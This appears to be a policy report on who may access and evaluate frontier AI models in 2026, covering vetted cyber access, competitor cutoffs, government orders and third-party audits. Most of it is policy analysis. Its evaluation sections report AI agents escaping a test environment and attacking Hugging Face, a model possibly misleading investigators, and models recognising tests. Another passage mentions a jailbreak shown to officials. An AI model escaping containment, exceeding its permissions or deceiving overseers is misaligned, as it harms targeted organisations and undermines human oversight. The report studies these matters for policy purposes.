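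Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated two abilities that an attacker needs. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in code. The second is developing an exploit, which means working out how to use that weakness, for example to run commands on someone else's machine.

For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics' claim that the two models were equally good relied partly on tests of an earlier version of Mythos, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

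The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos's main advantages in this kind of work seem to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

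If Epoch AI is right, the restriction hindered attackers more than it hindered excluded defenders. Attackers lost access to the ability that had improved most, while defenders could still look for flaws with models that anyone could buy. The excluded defenders did lose access to a model that could prove a suspected flaw is real by building an exploit for it, which saves a security team a lot of work.

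The benefit of a head start is temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By late June Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, already thought that governments could no longer confine such abilities to well-meaning users. By then Anthropic itself had moved much closer to general release. On 2 June it wrote that it knew of no developer with safeguards robust enough to allow the sale of Mythos-level abilities to everyone. A week later it launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, though many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

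### Vetting users

Limiting access to a chosen few works badly for cybersecurity because defenders and attackers make the same requests, such as asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code. OpenAI chose to check the person asking. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme as a pilot in February, with a separate invitation-only route for teams that needed more permissive models. In April, OpenAI added higher tiers and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Fouad Matin, a researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

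OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the programme worked in May. Suppose a security engineer wants to test a fix for a published flaw in React, a popular web-programming tool, and asks GPT-5.5 for a program that exploits the flaw.

1. Without vetting, an automated classifier may flag the conversation and block it, or the model may decline and offer something safer, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. The blocking message points to the vetting programme.
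2. The engineer applies, and OpenAI checks the engineer's identity and decides whether to approve access for defensive work.
3. The engineer secures the account. Since 1 June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on protection against phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their login details. An organisation can instead confirm that its own login system has such protection. Without this step, a criminal could steal a vetted account and get its privileges without passing any check.
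4. The classifiers now refuse less. The same request produces a deliberately vulnerable test server, a working exploit and instructions.
5. The engineer asks the model to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 still declines, even for a vetted user, and offers to help check systems that the engineer owns.

GPT-5.5-Cyber would carry out the last request. OpenAI gave this model to a smaller group, under stronger checks and monitoring, for work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems. OpenAI had trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Even vetted users were still forbidden to do some things, including stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems.

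OpenAI's programme is much more open than Glasswing was in April. Unvetted users can still use GPT-5.5 for ordinary work, and users who are refused at least know that there is a process to go through. But an identity check can't show what somebody will do later, and the model can't tell from a web address whether a user has permission to attack the site, so OpenAI relies on monitoring. OpenAI also still controls access to the restricted functions, because it sets the requirements and decides who has met them. A user it approves must apply separately to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, although there are proposals for developers to share the results of such checks.

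### Cutting off a competitor

Windsurf made a coding tool that ran on models from several developers, including Anthropic. In spring 2025 the press reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. In early June Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf for three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and a version of 3.7 Sonnet that reasons at greater length. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), written before the start-up Cognition bought the company. Windsurf said it had been willing to keep paying.

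Windsurf found some Claude capacity at other cloud providers, but not enough. It removed Claude from its free plans and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 25% off the usual rate. Users could still use Claude with their own API key, but they had to open an account with Anthropic and pay it directly, which made them Anthropic's customers instead of Windsurf's.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). The main one was OpenAI's expected takeover of Windsurf: "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The other was that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners. Later events fit the first reason better. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and within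 days all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, competed with Windsurf both before and after the takeover failed, so that rivalry seems less likely to explain the cutoff.

The two reasons can reinforce each other. Suppose a developer earns $4 a month on each of the 100,000 users of a coding app that runs on its model, and $16 a month on each user of its own coding tool. Cutting off the app costs the developer $400,000 a month, so it is profitable only if more than 25,000 of the app's users move to the developer's tool. Far fewer will move if the app can switch to an equally good model.

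If the developer is short of compute and can sell the freed capacity to someone else for $3 per user, it needs only about 7,700 users to move. A developer with more demand than it can serve can afford to drop a rival, and would have to drop or limit some customers anyway. The example leaves out the damage to the developer's reputation. Other customers will notice, and some will make sure they can switch.

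Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) argues that developers have more reason to restrict competitors' access to their models as they move from selling models to selling finished applications. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product. Read literally, this could cover any coding app and many legal or financial ones. Anthropic has not applied the terms that broadly, and Cursor, a large competitor of Claude Code, still offers Claude. But a company in Cursor's position depends on Anthropic continuing not to do so. Google's and OpenAI's terms are narrower and forbid using their services or outputs to develop competing models.

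Anthropic has also cut off rival developers. In August 2025 it ended OpenAI's access, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before its launch. In January 2026 it blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor. These cases are less troubling for competition than cutting off an app maker, because companies that train their own frontier models are the least likely to need another developer's models.

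The harm an app maker suffers from losing access to a model depends on the available substitutes. Brookings points out that in early 2026 a coding app could choose between three similarly good American models, with cheap Chinese open-weight models as a fallback. It also notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had almost 90% of the enterprise market and that all three now sell coding tools, so all three could in principle refuse to supply a competing app maker. American antitrust law would offer little help, because even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a competitor. The neutrality rule that Brookings prefers would need a new statute.

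A developer could go further and keep its best model for its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued in July 2026 that a company with a large lead does best by selling its model at a high price. If its lead is narrow, the price of models will soon fall, and the company may earn more by using the model to build products that nobody else can match. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, rejected the idea and said he wanted everyone to have the technology. Developers also have a financial reason not to do this for now, since they would lose most of their API revenue.

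### Government orders

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that directed agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for these models. Developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would choose those partners together with the government. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

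Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order's 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, although news reports often described it as a review before public release. The order never defines "trusted partners" and sets no date by which anyone else must get the model, so a developer and the government could agree to keep a model within a small group indefinitely.

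Ten days later the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even when it happens inside the country.

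Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, because it had no way to apply a nationality rule immediately, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* explains. An address or a payment card shows roughly where a customer is but not their citizenship, and thousands of people may use a single company account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality.

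Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter contained no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If this account is complete, the directive removed very little danger. Outsiders can't judge whether it is complete, because the government did not publish its evidence.

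Anthropic said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent and based on technical facts. The two models became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had shown its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials, and said the government had requested the limited release. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

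### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to a licensing system without a law behind it. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank leans left, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described a "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

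GPT-5.6 fits the description well. Its developer asked for permission, waited and got it, and had good reason to fear the consequences of going ahead without it. Fable 5 is different, and in some ways worse for the developer. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the American government and others to test the model's safeguards, but three days after the launch it lost the right to sell the model to foreigners. An ordinary licence would have given Anthropic a published standard to meet and probably a way to appeal.

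The review framework has not filled this gap. The administration finished the framework by early August but told a handful of invited companies that it would not publish it. Semafor reported industry concerns that other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review's results, or even disclose that it took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman did say in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive. In November the administration declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

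Keeping the hacking tests secret is defensible, since a detailed list of what the government looks for could help attackers or let developers train for the test. The case for keeping the procedure, the deadlines and the criteria for trusted partners secret is weaker. In a hypothetical example from the Center for American Progress, a president names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's, and nobody outside knows.

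### Why few developers make such orders easy

The directive of 12 June was a single letter to Anthropic, which by that evening was switching off a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic hosted the model and could shut it off centrally, so officials did not have to find the users or search computers. They could not have recalled an open-weight model this way.

An order is enforceable because developers host their models, but it would have little effect if there were many developers. If thirty companies had sold models as good as Fable 5, customers would have switched to another one right away. The government would then have needed a general rule, which takes longer to write, is easier to challenge in court and gives every developer a reason to join the challenge. With three or four developers, officials can deal with each one separately. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the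 Frontier* argues that the lack of common standards for access makes this worse, since each company negotiates its own terms. A company already fighting the Pentagon over a supply-chain designation, as Anthropic was, is in a poor position to refuse a nominally voluntary request.

Developers can also gain from the arrangement. RUSI notes that being a trusted partner may help a company win government contracts. Just Security goes further, arguing that the leading companies can borrow the state's authority while keeping smaller competitors out. The events of the summer only partly support this. Anthropic lost 19 days of sales of its best models, and OpenAI had to delay its broad launch by about two weeks. Both could absorb the loss, but a smaller company with one product might not have survived it.

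### European users

Europeans have faced several of these kinds of refusal. The European Commission spent weeks in April and May trying to get access to Mythos Preview. It had held four or five unsuccessful meetings with Anthropic when OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission's AI Office and to European businesses and governments. Schaefer reports two possible explanations for Anthropic's refusal. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic wanted only proven testers, and the EU's office, unlike the British institute, had no track record. The other explanation is that the US government opposed wider access. The EU could have addressed the first problem by building a good testing team, but that would not have ended the US government's opposition.

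Until recently, European regulation was the more common obstacle. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. The delays seldom affected the best models. The model ranked highest at the time was never delayed in the UK, and the only such delay in the EU was 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus.

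In the first five months of 2026, the four companies released every public model in Europe without delay. They did not release some other models, such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the public anywhere. GovAI concludes that American security policy may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than their own regulation. The change matters because the EU can amend its own data protection law but not American export controls.

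The shutdown in June caused alarm across Europe. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The practical damage was probably small, since few hospitals can have come to depend on a model in three days and Anthropic's older models still worked, but the next model to be shut down might have been in use for a year. Politicians were reacting mainly to the discovery that Washington could cut off access overnight, and would do so to allies.

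Europe can't replace these models quickly. Its best-known developer, the French company Mistral, is behind the American leaders. In early June the Commission proposed a law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity, but that would take five to seven years. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would rather see Europe build smaller and more efficient models than join the race. RUSI expects restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A government that restricts access to its companies' models gains leverage in the short run, but it also gives foreign customers a reason to rely less on those models.

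### Access in December 2026

Organisations outside the United States may not be able to get Mythos even if they apply. *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), an unofficial guide from mythos.one, reports that in September access to Mythos 5.1, the previous version, was limited to American organisations. If that is right, some of the foreign organisations that joined Glasswing in June had less access three months later. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported in September that OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of users first.

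On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models so its safety and security measures could catch up. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei called for mandatory outside testing and for risk assessments that cover models companies use only internally.

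The pause extends what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview to all its new frontier models. Customers keep the models they already have. Anthropic can use a new model for its own research after two weeks, but has given no date for public release. The safety reasons are plausible, and Amodei said that holding back models had already led to "costly delays". But a developer that kept its best models to itself for commercial reasons would look much the same from outside, at least for the first few months. Selling products that run on models its customers can't buy would be one sign that Anthropic had commercial reasons.

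## Who may evaluate the models

People outside a company can't tell whether it is holding a model back for safety or for profit unless independent evaluators can examine its work, and evaluators usually need the developer's permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats this as normal in its report on third-party assessments. Its members choose when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, based on what they expect to produce useful results.

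### How a developer can shape what evaluators find

A developer can influence what the public learns about its model without asking evaluators to change their findings. It can hire biology experts when the model's main danger is hacking, give evaluators access only a few days before launch, or keep the right to approve their report. Customers, insurers and legislators then can't tell whether the model passed rigorous testing or never underwent it.

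NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its work to fit that schedule, but then got four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

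Evaluators also want developers to invite them back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. This pressure applies even to evaluators who take no money from developers.

### Evaluation, audit and certification

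An evaluation measures a property of a model, such as its ability to plan a cyberattack. An audit checks what a company claims and does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to non-public information. Certification is a recognised body's formal statement that a product or company meets a published standard.

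With cars, a crash test is an evaluation, comparing a manufacturer's defect records with its public statements is an audit, and approving a car model for the road is certification. Frontier AI has many evaluations, few audits of this kind, and no agreed pass mark for certification.

People in the field often confuse these terms. Patrick Sullivan, who works for a compliance firm, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that the phrase "AI audit" makes it almost impossible to know what someone is talking about. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control, explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything.

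### What evaluators can find at each level of access

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels, which combine access to the model with information about it. The paper also treats the time allowed as part of access.

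| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal values | Substantial | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all internal values and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes, or releases that depend on the result |

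An evaluator with only the public API is below AL1. It can find jailbreaks and bad behaviour that ordinary users might also come across, but the model's safeguards hide what it could do without them, and limits on the number of requests make rare abilities hard to detect. Black-box access before release can be much better if the developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse requests, or shows the model's written reasoning.

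Limited access can produce a false negative, where a test misses a real danger. Suppose a model without safeguards completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and the public version's safeguards block nine out of ten requests. The public version then succeeds in 0.5% of attempts. An evaluator with four days can make 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is 0.995^100, or about 61%, so the evaluator will probably report no sign of the ability.

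With 20 days and 500 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to 8%. With 100 attempts on a version without safeguards, it is 0.6%. Missing the ability matters because an attacker who gets around the safeguards, or steals the weights, has a model that succeeds 5% of the time.

Grey-box access can make the search more efficient. Before a model writes each piece of text, it calculates a probability for every possible continuation. If it gives the correct next step of a dangerous procedure a 2% chance, an evaluator who can see the probabilities learns this immediately. Without them, the evaluator would need 50 samples on average to see the step once.

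White-box access also lets the evaluator retrain the model to remove its refusals, or look for internal signs that it is hiding something. Such access is becoming more important because models increasingly recognise tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

Even full access to a model reveals little about how the company uses it. In summer 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No test of the finished model could have reconstructed the attack. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research got access to OpenAI's internal records and examined the activity of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

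The investigators had access to the records but still depended on OpenAI. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), they used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits and had an OpenAI model do much of the reading. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### How far to trust an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the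 leading companies.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors at these levels would take progressively less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

A high access level doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. An evaluator may have white-box access to a model and still have to trust the developer's claim that it uses the same model internally. Audits also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

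### Evaluators inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, the leading developers promised to give evaluators access. In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Each company still chooses its own evaluator.

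Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture, which also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

Anthropic's later agreement with METR is more convincing. UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications. It can still remove a few kinds of information from them, such as customer data and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified.

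Only METR has the top tier of access so far. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, run narrow tests and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks. METR's position is weaker, because it is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors.

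OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Depending on the task, the four firms may see unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

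A potentially important condition bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

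### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given no details and put nothing in writing. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once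 needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards. All three believe OpenAI's reasons were pretexts.

OpenAI said that the three had repeatedly broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers had written to its leadership asking it to keep its promises to outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. METR declined to comment.

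The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Mowshowitz, who is more sympathetic to the researchers, grants in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain a dismissal. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but the two organizations signed a new agreement about six weeks later.

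Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make evaluations worse. Evaluators rely on employees to tell them which records exist and where to look, and employees who don't know what they may say will probably say less. The researchers also asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside organisations. Such rules would help whether or not the dismissals were justified.

### Who pays the evaluators

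According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, METR announced $71 million in new funding commitments over six months in 2026. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but it accepts free use of their models. It has disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

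METR's donors may have interests too. The blogger Kevin Bass alleged in September that part of METR's support can be traced to the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos did not verify the claim, and Moskovitz has said that he gets no personal benefit from the shares. If Bass is right about the money, the conflict is still much weaker than if Anthropic paid METR a fee, but evaluators should disclose such links.

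AI auditors are often compared to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid for the ratings and could shop around for the one they wanted. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, worries that AI audits could develop the same problem.

A developer that shops around for evaluators can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is dangerous and three evaluators each have an independent 30% chance of missing the danger. If the developer hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report, the public will see a clean report 66% of the time. If all three evaluators publish, all three reports will be clean only 3% of the time. Publishing every report helps less if the evaluators have the same limited access, because they will tend to miss the same things.

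The comparison with bond ratings is only partly right today. Many evaluators are nonprofits that want access more than fees, and a developer doesn't yet need a good report to sell its model. If laws start to require audits, developers will have more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Siegel-Singh suggests that companies and governments pay into a common pool, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them. It would also rotate evaluators who worked with a single company so that they didn't become too close to it.

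Capital spending is an awkward basis for the contribution, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and would pay little. A charge of 0.05% of compute spending would instead raise about $25 million from OpenAI in 2026. That is a trivial cost for the company, but money may not be the main constraint on evaluation. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A fund also can't make a developer give evaluators access to its models.

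### California's laws and the November report

In September 2026 California passed two laws about evaluators. One, Senate Bill 813 (reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", evaluators with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers may pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

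The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may check whether a company's internal controls satisfy state law. Anyone will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules.

SB 813 and AB 1405 are both weaker than earlier drafts. One draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify models and given the developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over harm. Under the final law, a completed audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case. The law also has a provision that no developer has to hire a verification organisation. A draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, while the final version only forbids them to seek or accept a job there during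 the audit.

Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and asked four experts to recommend stronger ones. In their report, published on 18 November, they proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

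Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lacked expertise or independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the group wants California to consider assigning auditors to companies. State assignment would protect auditors' independence better than a common fund, because a critical auditor would no longer need the developer's goodwill to get more work. It would also let state officials favour or exclude auditors, so the state would need to publish its criteria and perhaps choose auditors at random.

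The report also suggests a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would be harmless if audits were compulsory, but while they are voluntary, it would tax only the companies that agree to them. None of the recommendations is law yet.

### Common terms for access

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September that called for standards for independent evaluation. They asked developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the company's own safety staff. They also asked developers to choose evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and limit their conflicts of interest.

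These terms work best together. Having several evaluators adds little if the developer decides which reports to publish, and an evaluator who has seen almost nothing gains little from editorial control. Common terms would also make it harder for a developer to replace a demanding evaluator with one that asks for less. METR has already negotiated some improvements. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report, whereas some earlier agreements had required approval. But METR has a strong reputation and does work that developers want, so a new evaluator would have much less bargaining power.

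One objection is that companies tend to do the minimum when they test only to satisfy a law. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, says this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. A fixed list of tests would probably have this effect, especially as AI changes quickly. A rule about access is harder to satisfy mechanically, because it can guarantee evaluators 20 days and the relevant records but let them choose the tests.

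Developers also worry about secrets. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it outputs, misuse a version without safeguards, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. Admitting five evaluators instead of one creates more chances for a leak. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely and that developers can manage the risk with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms. Evaluators could also run some tests inside secure hardware that hides the weights.

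The most serious leaks would be of model weights or known gaps in safeguards, because even one could do lasting damage. That is a reason to vet evaluators carefully and give only a few the deepest access. Limiting an evaluator to four days instead of 20 is harder to justify on these grounds, since most of the risk comes from granting any access.

The developers could also end up writing the standard. SB 813 requires the state to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, but they might favour tests that their own companies' models pass easily. They could also make audits so elaborate that smaller rivals can't afford them. A $10 million annual audit would cost less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spends on compute for research and internal use. Established evaluators have a similar interest in licensing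 rules that are hard for newcomers to meet.

### Who decides under the current proposals

OpenAI's views on who should test its models are clearest in its November agreements. The Frontier Model Forum's report, which covers the industry more generally, describes assessors who confirm a developer's results, test its claims with their own methods, or add expertise the developer lacks. The Forum wants assessors to be independent and qualified, but presents its advice as a description of current practice, not a set of requirements.

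Government institutes have written more about methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The paper explains how outside evaluators should choose tests, run them and find errors, and warns that poor prompting can make a model look less capable than it is. But it covers only automatically graded tests. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and most of the special problems of testing agents, so it would have been little help with the Hugging Face attack.

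| Proposal or agreement | Who may test | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's November agreements | Four named organisations | OpenAI, by contract |
| Frontier Model Forum | Qualified, independent assessors | Each developer |
| International network of government institutes | Current and new outside evaluators | Not covered |
| California's SB 813 | Any evaluator; the state designates some as experts | Each developer |
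| California's expert group | Licensed auditors | The state requires testing and might assign the auditor |

Only the proposal from California's expert group would take much of this decision away from developers. The EU's panel of 60 independent experts, set up in June, is a partial alternative. The panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate, and a third of its members can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. Neither step requires the developer's invitation.

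AEF-1 relies on disclosure instead. Evaluators who adopt it answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. It can't make a developer wait 20 days, but SecureBio's disclosure at least shows that the Astra test took four days.

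## What interoperability means for AI systems

Interoperability is the ability of products from different makers to work together through a shared interface. For example, any web browser can open any company's website because browsers and websites follow the same published rules. A bank or an app maker that has built its work around one AI developer's model may find it expensive to switch to a rival's, and common technical standards could lower that cost.

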